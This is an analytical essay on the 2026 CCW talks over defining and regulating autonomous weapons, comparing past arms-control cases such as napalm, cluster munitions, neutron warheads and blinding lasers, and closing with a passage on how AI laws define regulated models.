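Governments have tried to define autonomous weapons without first agreeing to a binding rule on them. The governments that met in Oslo in 2007 did the reverse with cluster munitions. They promised to ban those that caused unacceptable harm, then argued about which ones did. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A group of government experts has discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the CCW, and agreed on a description of them on 4 September 2026. Because its members had not agreed that any binding rule would follow, each government was arguing about the scope of a treaty that might never exist, and had to guess what the treaty would forbid.

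### Three names for one weapon

Critics call these weapons "killer robots" (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), and the main campaign group, Stop Killer Robots, took its name from the phrase. The campaign does not use the phrase when it discusses drafts. Its delegate in Geneva talked about "autonomous weapon systems", which is also the ICRC's term.

The CCW's official term for these weapons is "lethal autonomous weapon systems", usually shortened to LAWS. The word "lethal" appears in the expert group's title and mandate, and a few governments treat it as a limit on what the group may discuss, so the word has become part of the dispute over a treaty's scope. Austria responds that international humanitarian law has no category of lethal weapons. The UN General Assembly uses the term both with and without "lethal". Its December 2025 resolution has the word in its title,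 but the text refers to "autonomous weapons systems".

### From the December draft to the September text

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds of talks. One version is dated 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). Paragraph 25 of the report adopted nine months later covers the same subject in different words.

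| Point | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes up the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethality | Not in the opening sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
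| Human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
| People set the target's parameters in advance | Still an autonomous weapon | Still one, unless they determine the specific target or group of targets |
| Use that kills nobody | Still an autonomous weapon | Still one, if the system is capable of killing |
| Later changes | Allowed | Allowed |

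Both texts offer a "characterization" rather than a definition. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August 2026, in which Pakistan's delegate explained the difference. He said a characterization describes the systems under discussion without permitting or prohibiting anything, and negotiators can refine it later. Norway argued that it was therefore safer to make the description too broad, because governments would find it easier to narrow the scope later than to widen it.

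China and India worried that a definition could cover too much. China did not want it to include weapons that have long existed, and India feared that rules on "technological components" would hinder civilian research, because most of these components have more peaceful uses than military ones.

### Must an autonomous weapon be lethal?

In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the characterization of autonomous weapons (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, SIPRI, 2026). Most other states wanted to delete it. They argued that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, and that the word would leave a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy objects. As a compromise, the December draft kept "lethal" in the name but added a clause saying that non-lethal use did not exempt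 a system.

By August 2026 India had joined the four in asking for lethality in the opening sentence, but they did not all want the same wording, and the differences would have mattered. Russia proposed the words "causing death to a person", explaining that the text would otherwise also cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure. Under this simple effects test, a drone that destroyed an unmanned radar would not be an autonomous weapon, but the same drone would be one if it hit a radar and killed the crew. Norway objected that nobody could classify a weapon this way until somebody had fired it.

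China wanted to limit the term to systems designed to kill people and able to do so. Israel also preferred "designed to", arguing that design shows a weapon's intended use and that earlier CCW protocols already contain the phrase. India liked the phrase too but did not insist on it. Under this test, any autonomous weapon that its maker described as a weapon against vehicles, radars or drones would have fallen outside new rules. Norway pointed out that most weapons are designed to strike things with force, not specifically to kill people, and that users choose the purpose. Its delegate added that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove".

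Norway also thought that a design test would narrow the category to anti-personnel systems. The ICRC (2026) most wants governments to ban these weapons, since it has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. China's definition might have worked quite well for such a ban, but without one it would mainly have exempted all other autonomous weapons.

The United States, India and Israel suggested adding the phrase "with lethal force". France and Switzerland opposed any such addition, France because international humanitarian law does not define lethality, and Switzerland because it thought the new words would start new arguments about interpretation. The chair was reluctant to write "designed to" into the text, and implied that he was not fond of the existing protocol that uses that wording.

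The opening sentence now includes wording that supporters of "lethal" wanted, about engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", but the group's interpretation of it favors their opponents. A few hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. One was that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement. They also included the point that the characterization does not depend on a system's designed purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to make it depend on these and had not adopted them. The clause on non-lethal use survived as paragraph 25(b), and the chair said that it forms a single package with the opening sentence. A system that can kill is therefore an autonomous weapon even when it only wounds somebody or destroys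 a truck.

No delegation disputed this reading when the chair invited comments. But his statement is not part of the paragraph, so a government that wants to exempt an anti-radar drone can argue from the wording alone that the drone engages radars and not lives.

### What must the machine do by itself?

Governments have also disagreed for years about which steps a machine must perform alone to count as an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the characterization to require that the machine identify possible targets, select one and engage it. They regarded identification as a precondition for selection and warned that without that requirement the group's work would extend to ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so adding the word could only narrow the scope. For example, the owner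 of a weapon that homes in on any strong radar signal could keep it outside the rules by saying that it detects signals but identifies nothing.

Both the December draft and the September text require all three steps. Norway said that accepting this was a big concession. South Africa wanted the text to say "positively identify", hoping to make weapons more reliable. Norway shared that aim but saw that adding "positively" to a characterization would have the opposite effect, because a weapon too crude to positively identify its targets would fall outside the rules. A reliability requirement belongs among the duties, where an unreliable weapon would violate it.

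A newer dispute, over how much a human must decide in advance, took up more of the last week. Under a clause in the December draft, setting "the parameters of the target(s)" was not enough to exclude a system from the definition. By June 2026 the chair had added a sentence excluding systems for which the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Türkiye insisted on keeping this exclusion in full, and Israel called it a necessary safeguard. China wanted to delete the December clause because it might cover missiles.

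Pakistan explained that soldiers usually define a group of targets by its characteristics, such as all the tanks in a district. If that counted as a "specific group", the characterization's second sentence would cancel its first, and a weapon that searched the district and chose which tanks to attack would fall outside the characterization. In Pakistan's view, such weapons were the reason for holding the talks. The ICRC, Austria, Norway and Switzerland preferred "group of specific targets", which would have required each tank in the group to be a specific target.

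The chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets" but recorded that it means a group the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, and not a class of objects from which the system chooses. Pakistan had asked for roughly this understanding to be recorded, so it got most of what it wanted, though the clarification is not in the text itself.

### Four weapons under both texts

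| System | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition sent against a type of target | Inside | Inside |
| Loitering munition sent against one chosen target | Unclear | Outside |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Inside | Probably inside |
| Weapon that can kill but only injures | Inside | Inside |
| Weapon that cannot kill | Probably inside | Outside |
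| Network of separate sensors and launchers | Inside if "functionally integrated" | Inside if "operating together" |

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it attacks. If its operator tells it to look for radars and it finds one, it has performed all three steps, and both texts cover it. If the operator picks out one particular launcher before take-off, the September text excludes the munition. The December draft had no such exclusion, so whether it covered the munition depended on whether choosing a target was the same as setting its parameters.

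Brazil thought the exclusion was too broad. It was meant to leave out "fire-and-forget" missiles, which reach their target soon after launch. A loitering munition may search for its chosen target for hours or days, and civilians may have gathered around the target by the time it strikes. Brazil proposed that the attackers must also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement", and Switzerland and Peru showed interest. The understandings that the chair read out on the last evening covered groups of targets but not the time of the engagement.

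A ship's close-in gun shoots down missiles seconds before they hit. The crew switch it to automatic because people are too slow. It then identifies, selects and engages targets without them, so the December draft covered it. Under the September text, it matters that the gun could kill people, as it would if it fired on a manned aircraft. The new exclusion doesn't seem to apply, because the crew have chosen a class of targets and not a specific one. A test based on design would clearly have exempted the gun, because its makers built it to stop missiles. Norway did not mind including such guns, since they raise few worries about human control, but it accepted that other governments wanted to keep existing and uncontroversial weapons out. Those governments can still ask for an exemption later under paragraph 25(c), so the characterization could still change.

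The two texts differ most over weapons that can injure but not kill, such as an autonomous laser that blinds soldiers. The December draft covered any system that could engage a target, although a lawyer could have argued that the word "lethal" in its name excluded such weapons. The September text requires a capability to cause death, and paragraph 25(b) keeps only systems with that capability within the definition. Few weapons are incapable of killing, so the gap is probably small in practice.

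Networked systems are the hardest case. In a modern air defence system, a radar on one vehicle may spot an aircraft, software in a command post may confirm it, and a launcher several kilometres away may fire. Russia wanted the characterization to cover such systems as well as single machines, and considered "functionally integrated" an elegant way to do this. The American delegation said the phrase did not work and suggested "whose integrated functions enable the system" to act. Israel feared that it would cover information sources that are not part of the weapon, and proposed "their integral technological components".

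The chair replaced "functional integration" with "operating together", which was supposed to mean the same thing without words that delegations read differently. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the two terms are equivalent. He reads functional integration as covering only the components a weapon needs. It would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it, but the station and the battery arguably operate together. In a large network, the sensor that finds a target and the launcher that attacks it may also change from one engagement to the next, so nobody can say in advance which machines make up the weapon.

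Sari adds that the word "capable" widens the scope again, because a sensor may count merely because it could contribute to an attack. Governments that have accepted Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons, and they might now have to review equipment that is not a weapon. If he is right, the phrase that replaced "functionally integrated" after Israel objected suits Israel less than the original.

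### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The characterization only identifies the weapons, whereas most governments want to regulate the part people play in using them. For years the best-known demand was for "meaningful human control", which some states regard as a condition of obeying international humanitarian law. Bruun and colleagues cite a draft protocol that fourteen governments, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted in 2023, and read the phrase as implying constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Other governments, including France, Germany and Sweden, argued that the kind of human involvement the law requires depends on the context.

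In 2025 the chair's compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", won wide support, but governments disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC considered control and judgment an implicit requirement of existing law. The United States called them useful guidance on how to comply with that law, but not legal requirements. India and Israel asked whether the phrase applied during design and deployment as well as use.

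The December draft listed practical measures, which are more informative than the phrase itself. It said states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission without a human, and that they can switch it off in time or it will disable itself. Under these measures, a commander could release a weapon without watching it if the limits were tight enough.

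By August 2026 the wording in the draft had become "control and human judgment", and the group kept it in September. Britain favoured this order because it saw judgment as something only a person can exercise, and control as measures that states build around their systems. Because "human" now describes only the judgment, a geographical limit in the software is easier to count as control. Cuba had asked the group to include "meaningful human control" throughout a system's life.

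Türkiye formally stated that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. It also wanted to protect functions that a person has authorised in advance, such as navigation and self-defence. Russia accepts that human control is important but says each state should decide what form it takes. Given these readings, the phrase commits a reluctant government to very little beyond what it already accepts.

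The chair also deleted a whole paragraph because governments disagreed over whether it should say "shall" or "should". The December draft said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing", acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Austria's later complaint that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

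The final session ran so late that the chair stopped the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September, so AFP dated the agreement to Saturday. All 128 parties accepted the report. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

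The report went to a conference of the CCW's parties in Geneva, due to meet from 16 to 20 November. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, more than 70 had, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

That is just over half of the 128 parties, and readiness to negotiate is a lower bar than support for a binding treaty. The 42-state statement had left open whether the result should be binding. In 2025, 156 states voted for a General Assembly resolution (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), but it only asked the CCW to complete its work "with a view to future negotiation". A better measure is support for the proposal at the conference to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed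 it early in the week. A dozen states would have preferred a deadline of one year.

The CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening delegations had put square brackets around all the operative parts of the proposal and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A protocol to the CCW binds the states that accept it, while an instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration.

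On Friday afternoon a new version contained the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols. Through the night the treaty's supporters gave up one element after another. The protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

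The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Their previous mandate, from 2023, was to "consider and formulate", also by consensus, the elements of an instrument, whose legal status it left open. Moving from elements to a whole instrument is some progress, but the new mandate still doesn't settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. Løvold is a disappointed supporter of a treaty, and some of his account comes from corridor conversations about a closed meeting, but the wording of the two mandates supports his main point.

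Russia had given its reasons in September, when it said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it had heard no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to limit. Delegates at the conference said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

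Løvold says the United States and Russia both weakened the text, though he attributes the refusal to accept the word "negotiate" to Russia. American delegates had set out their legal position earlier, in the expert group. In their view, control and judgment are good practice and not existing law, so a protocol that required them would impose something new. That fits a sentence that appeared in the conference drafts, saying the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". The American position is more consistent than critics allow, but it depends on the disputed claim that existing law does not already require human control.

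Campaigners thought the outcome was worse than a delay. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, called it an "empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already deploying the technology and that waiting "puts civilians and humanity at risk". In August, Ukraine, which is at war, had supported the rolling text as a basis but warned that an instrument would be effective only if states were ready to accept it.

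Supporters of a treaty could now take the matter to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did over landmines and cluster munitions. In 2025 most states still preferred the CCW. They had the chance to reconsider after November, but a treaty written elsewhere would probably lack the Russian and American signatures that made the CCW worthwhile.

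## Did the wording cause these outcomes, or did military interest?

The Geneva conference of November 2026 ended in a dispute over the word "negotiate", but Russia may have wanted to keep autonomous weapons, in which case it would have objected to any wording that led to a ban. Scholars have argued since the landmine treaty of 1997 about whether wording or military interest causes such outcomes. A few comparisons help separate the two, because in each of them the weapon or its name stayed the same while the outcome changed.

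### The argument that words matter

The political scientist Richard Price argued that the landmine campaign of the 1990s succeeded largely by shifting the burden of proof. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades, and critics had to show why they should stop. Campaigners then published so much evidence about maimed civilians that governments had to explain why they still needed the weapon. The military case turned out to be weaker than most people had assumed. In a review of 26 conflicts published by the ICRC in 1996, a retired British brigadier found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome.

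Campaigners now use this method deliberately. *Reversing the Burden of Proof* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, recounts a meeting where practitioners kept talking about the need to make governments prove that a weapon was harmless. According to the post, they seemed to treat this as a tactic for particular campaigns, not as a general principle. If so, opponents of the next weapon will again start with the burden of proof.

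The fullest argument that wording mattered comes from the Oslo Process on cluster munitions. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, drew on nearly 90 interviews and his own notes from the talks. He concluded that the promise to ban weapons causing "unacceptable harm", and the practice of defining a category in order to ban it, let governments with very different aims converge. Many officials changed their minds, some repeatedly, about how reliable and useful the weapons were and how badly they hurt civilians. Agreement on what counted as unacceptable came late. This suggests that the treaty did more than record decisions governments had already made, although any of them could still have withdrawn on the last day.

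Borrie thinks the treaty's opponents also used arguments as a tactic. Leaked American diplomatic cables strengthened his view that Washington manufactured the issue of joint operations to slow its allies' move towards a ban. Joint operations did raise a real legal difficulty, because the draft treaty forbade parties to assist anyone who used the weapons. But if he is right, American officials believed that an argument could change what allied governments did.

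Political scientist Margarita Petrova studied how Britain went from obstructing the cluster munitions ban to championing it. In her account, campaigners held officials to their own humanitarian claims and offered them praise for leading. Officials who had called the weapon indispensable then had to show that it was useful enough to justify the harm. So argument can change beliefs about military usefulness, which explanations based on military interest tend to treat as fixed. Petrova also notes in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019) that the landmine and cluster munition bans spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them.

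The United States did partly restrict landmines. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces 25 years of American policy to explain why the Obama administration announced in 2014 that it would follow almost all of a ban the United States had not joined. Campaigners and domestic politicians kept pointing out that officials' actions did not match what they said about civilian harm, and successive administrations made concessions to answer the criticism. But the Trump administration lifted most of the restrictions in 2020, which it could do without breaking a treaty.

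Even scholars who take campaigns seriously don't think a new framing is enough. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists it alongside money, strategic partnerships and uncertainty among policymakers. Campaigners have much less room to influence a government that already knows exactly why it wants a weapon.

### The argument that military interest decides

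Watts argues that traits of the weapon itself, such as its effectiveness and how widely armies have deployed it, largely determine whether states will accept a rule. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his list of traits to these systems, whose regulation was still undecided, and found that some traits favoured regulation and others worked against it. He thought the traits working against it were stronger, mainly because nobody was sure how effective the weapons would be, and he expected no widely ratified treaty on them in the immediate future.

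That forecast has held for ten years. It deserves more weight than his historical examples, because a list of six traits can explain almost any past outcome if a scholar decides afterwards which traits mattered most. His reason for the forecast has held up less well. Armies know far more about these weapons now than they did in 2016, and Russia objects because it sees their advantages as large, not because it finds them uncertain.

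In a 2022 paper on artificial intelligence and arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked whether governments would want a control and whether it could work. The first depends on how useful a weapon seems compared with how horrible it seems. The second depends partly on how clear the line is and whether anyone can check compliance. This gives wording a larger role than Watts does, since a label can make a weapon seem horrible and a definition can make a line clear. But success with one may not be enough. The neutron bomb, for example, seemed horrible to millions of people, but nobody drew a clear line around it.

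In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe focused on verification. They asked how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need close access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely embedded, that access exposes so many other secrets that governments refuse it. Arms control agreements are therefore least likely when a technology has both problems.

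Their question is useful even for weapons without a civilian use, because an inspector may also have to tell a forbidden weapon from a permitted one. An inspector could easily recognise a shell with 49 bomblets, but would struggle to detect a neutron warhead inside a Lance missile or to tell whether a laser is meant for eyes or for cameras. But states banned blinding lasers without any inspectors, so they can still agree to a rule that is hard to verify if they give up little by accepting it.

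### Why napalm got a protocol in 1980 and cluster munitions did not

The best-controlled comparison comes from the 1970s, when governments discussed napalm, a jellied petrol, and cluster munitions in the same meetings. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) asks why the CCW began with a protocol on incendiary weapons such as napalm but nothing on cluster munitions. Both weapons caused severe wounds and permanent disability. American forces had used both on a massive scale in Vietnam, which suggests that armies valued both. Opponents of a napalm rule brought studies to show how effective the weapon was.

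The main difference Rosert found between napalm and cluster munitions was how much attention they received. She counted references to both weapons in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from 1945 to October 1980, and in the records of the UN General Assembly, the ICRC's conferences and the CCW negotiations. The newspapers gave napalm 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions. They mentioned protests and similar public action against napalm 14 times as often, and criticism of its users or makers about eight times as often.

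Protest also creates attention, so the order of events matters. During the Korean War, daily UN communiqués reported napalm strikes as routine news for about a year before newspapers carried criticism of the forces using it, and for almost two years before they reported public campaigning. In March 1952 *The Guardian* described in detail a person burned by napalm. Readers who had seen the word every day learned what it meant, and churches and civic groups began to condemn the weapon. When reports came from Vietnam in the 1960s, the public recognised napalm quickly. Cluster munitions got the most attention in 1978, when Israel used American-supplied ones against civilian targets in Lebanon, but no further events kept them in the news.

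People also described the two weapons differently. Diplomats called cluster munitions "anti-personnel fragmentation weapons", and Rosert found that the most common descriptions of them were "anti-personnel" and "fragments". The most common description of napalm was "fire". Speakers and writers linked napalm to fear 78 times and cluster munitions only twice. They used some strong language about death, injury and children for both weapons, but Rosert argues that hardly anybody saw it in the case of cluster munitions because so few people were reading about them.

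Some governments did try to ban cluster munitions. In 1974 Sweden, Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Switzerland and Yugoslavia proposed banning fragmentation weapons "primarily suited for use against personnel", according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *History*. Other governments resisted. By 1976 the seven had largely stopped pushing, and delegates turned to subjects they had more hope of agreeing on, including napalm. During preparations for the CCW, only Mexico still proposed a ban on cluster munitions, and nobody sent a draft protocol on them to the main conference.

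Restricting napalm had more outside support than restricting cluster munitions. Two UN secretaries-general issued reports on napalm, and the General Assembly passed resolutions on it between 1972 and 1975. Delegates to the ICRC and CCW meetings appealed to public opinion 21 times when they discussed napalm, and never when they discussed cluster munitions. The United States was reluctant to accept a napalm protocol until the final days, and the Soviet Union would not agree unless the Americans did. By then the Vietnam War was over and newspapers were hardly covering the talks, but delegates still felt they could not end them without a rule on napalm.

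Military interest still explains part of the difference, because the proposals would have restricted armies to different degrees. The seven states wanted to ban a whole class of anti-personnel weapon, and Mexico's last text on cluster munitions still contained a prohibition. On napalm, Australia, the Netherlands and Indonesia proposed much weaker drafts, and the final protocol restricts use around civilians but lets armies drop napalm on soldiers in the open. The two weapons also may not have been equally hard to replace, even though both were used heavily in Vietnam.

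Public attention probably decided which of the two weapons got a protocol, and military interest kept that protocol weak. Rosert cites Human Rights Watch's count of at least 16 conflicts since 1980 that involved the use of incendiary weapons. She notes that these uses drew heavy criticism, so the stigma is broader than the law. When a government has no legal duty to stop, critics who invoke the word "napalm" can only appeal to that stigma.

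### Cluster munitions in two forums

Some of the governments that failed to ban cluster munitions in the 1970s succeeded in 2008. Norway was one of the seven sponsors of the 1974 proposal, had left the group by 1978, and started the Oslo Process in 2007. But too much else changed between 1974 and 2007 to isolate the effect of the wording. The Cold War ended, the landmine treaty gave campaigners a model, producers developed shells that detect their own targets, and researchers counted the duds in Lebanon.

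A better test is the period from February 2007 to May 2008, when the CCW and the Oslo Process worked on the same weapon at the same time. Borrie calls such parallel negotiations highly unusual. The weapon's military value and the evidence about duds were the same in both, but the CCW produced no rule and the Oslo Process produced a ban. The Oslo participants had promised a ban in advance, made owners of the weapon argue for exceptions, and could vote if consensus failed. They had also chosen to take part, which matters a great deal because the United States, Russia and China had not.

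Britain took part in both sets of talks, and its reversal is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that wording can change a government's policy. Within eighteen months it went from helping to write the CCW's weak compromise to giving up all its cluster munitions. The M85 bomblet was still as useful against an enemy, but Britain had new evidence that it failed more often than its makers said. Britain's allies were also about to sign a nearly finished treaty, and Article 21 of that treaty gave Britain protection for joint operations.

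For the states that joined, the wording caused much of the outcome, because it changed how much they would have to give up and how embarrassing a refusal would be. It had much less effect on the main producers outside the treaty. No treaty forbade the United States from sending cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023. The stigma didn't prevent the transfer, but it made the decision controversial, and people argued about its legitimacy as well as its legality. The interview *Beyond Black and White* (Rosert and Sauer, 2023) discusses this argument.

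### The neutron warhead in 1978 and 1981

Carter deferred the neutron warhead in 1978 and Reagan ordered it into production in 1981. In both years the public called it the neutron bomb, and the Warsaw Pact had a large lead in tanks, which the warhead was meant to offset.

So neither the label nor the number of tanks can explain the two decisions on its own. The president and the procedure had both changed. Carter wanted European governments to publicly commit to the weapon, so its name could hurt politicians in several countries before he made up his mind. Reagan did not ask the allies for commitments. The Heritage Foundation, which thought the weapon strengthened deterrence, complained that Carter had reached his decision in an "apparently erratic, almost improvisational" way.

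The name helped cause the delay of about three years, although Carter's doubts about the weapon's value also contributed. It probably still mattered under Reagan, since it made storing the warheads in the United States much easier than asking West Germany to take them. It had very little to do with the failure of the Soviet treaty, because Washington would not negotiate over this warhead separately, and a more careful definition from Moscow would not have changed that.

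### Four weapons compared

| Weapon | Public label | Type of test | Military value | Substitutes | Forum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron warhead | "Neutron bomb", notorious from 1977 | None agreed | High in NATO's plans, doubted by Carter | Larger fission warheads, with more damage to towns | NATO and the Geneva disarmament conference | Deferred in 1978, built from 1981, retired after 1991; no treaty |
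| Blinding laser | "Blinding weapons", little known | Purpose | Low; the Pentagon found no requirement | Rifles, and lasers aimed at equipment | CCW | Ban on use and transfer, 1995 |
| Cluster munition | "Cluster bomb", well known by 2006 | Feature | High for large armies, lower for many others | Target-seeking shells and fragmentation warheads, often expensive | Oslo Process, outside the CCW | Full ban in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China |
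| Autonomous weapon | "Killer robot", widely known | Mainly what the system can do, including whether it can kill | High and growing | Remotely controlled weapons, which can be too slow | CCW | Agreed description in 2026, no binding rule |

These four cases rule out some simple claims. A notorious name does not guarantee a ban, since the neutron bomb had one and never became the subject of a treaty. A famous name is not necessary either, since blinding lasers were banned even though few people had heard of them. The CCW's consensus rule gives every objector a veto, but it does not always prevent a ban.

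The table can't show which factor caused the outcomes. The two weapons that states banned had finished legal definitions, but the governments that signed also had tolerable substitutes for them. Either difference could explain the outcomes, and there are more possible causes than cases. The entries on military value also depend on judgment, and someone who knows how a case ended can easily decide that the weapon was never very useful.

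The table's columns also affect one another. Perry's policy statement of September 1995 supplied the core of the laser definition, so the Pentagon's view of its own needs shaped the test that the table lists as a separate factor. Influence can also run the other way, as when arguments about duds led governments to rate cluster munitions as less useful.

All four weapons are also famous cases that people have argued about at length. Governments have considered restricting many others that received less attention. Seven kinds of weapon were on the agenda when the CCW negotiations began in 1978, but only three got protocols. Flechettes (small metal darts), fuel-air explosives, small-calibre weapons and cluster munitions were dropped. One of the three protocols banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in a wound, which armies had hardly any use for. A fair test would have to include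 the lesser-known failures, which might favour the military explanation more strongly than the famous cases do.

### Are blinding lasers a precedent for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers because states adopted it before the lasers were in general use. In November 2015, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a report that presented the ban as a model for a pre-emptive ban on killer robots. Governments have more often tried to control a technology after armies and navies had it. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal* (2021), a law review article, gives submarines as one of Watts's examples of this.

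Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, replied that month that the laser protocol was a poor precedent because autonomous weapons mostly lacked the features that had made the laser ban possible. The protocol banned one narrow use of lasers and left armies with many other lasers and many other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous weapons were already in service, and governments expected large advantages from them.

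The Human Rights Watch report had already acknowledged that the two weapons differed, and argued that the case for a ban was stronger for autonomous weapons because they were more dangerous. That may be a good reason to want a treaty, but it does not address Crootof's question of whether states would agree to one. A government that expects to win battles with a weapon is unlikely to give it up because others find it more alarming.

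In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign against these weapons had borrowed its strategy from earlier campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and that the strategy suited those weapons better. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of object, so campaigners cannot simply point at the thing they want banned, as they could with landmines. Rosert and Sauer suggested that a rule requiring human control would fit the problem better than a ban on a category of weapon. Governments in Geneva have moved in that direction with their language on "control and human judgment".

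The technology may also be easy to acquire. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal* mentions a scientist who thought autonomous weapons might be easier to build than self-driving cars. If so, a ban would face the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because much of the hardware and software would also have ordinary uses. Blinding lasers came from military laboratories and a few specialist companies, and even these lasers were hard to tell from permitted ones.

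Crootof is right about the main differences, but one part of the laser precedent is still useful to campaigners. The United States opposed a protocol in January 1995 and supported one by September. The Pentagon's lack of a military requirement for blinding presumably had not changed, so the weapon's low value cannot explain the timing. Pressure from Human Rights Watch and members of Congress had made the policy harder to defend. The wording then determined how much the ban covered. Campaigning and wording explain a good deal of the result, but only because the Pentagon had little to lose.

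The closest equivalent to the 1995 laser protocol for autonomous weapons would be a narrow ban on systems designed or used to target people, as the ICRC has proposed. Armies could keep their defences against missiles and drones, much as they kept laser rangefinders. They would still have to give up more than they did under the laser protocol, because an autonomous drone that targets infantry has an obvious military use. It would also again be hard to prove what a weapon was designed to target.

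So far, wording explains little of the failure to regulate autonomous weapons. If the lack of a shared definition had been the main obstacle, the agreement of 4 September 2026 should have made a treaty easier to reach. All 128 parties to the CCW accepted the new description, but eleven weeks later Russia still refused to negotiate. Some parties may have accepted the description only because it did not bind them to anything, so it has not yet been seriously tested. Talks on prohibitions between Russia and the United States would test it, because each government would then know what each phrase would require it to give up.

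## How do AI laws define the systems they regulate, and what do those definitions miss?

Diplomats have not agreed on a binding rule for autonomous weapons, but the European Union and three American states have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models. Their rules for these models mostly require companies to assess risks, publish documents and report serious incidents. Each law relies on a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like the 400-gramme limit of 1868, the threshold is a feature test, and it appeals for a similar reason, as a company can work out the number before training. But legislators are worried about what a model can do, and computation is only a rough guide to that.

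### The enacted wording

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two relevant categories, the wider of which is the "general-purpose AI model". The definition, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. It sets no numerical threshold and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

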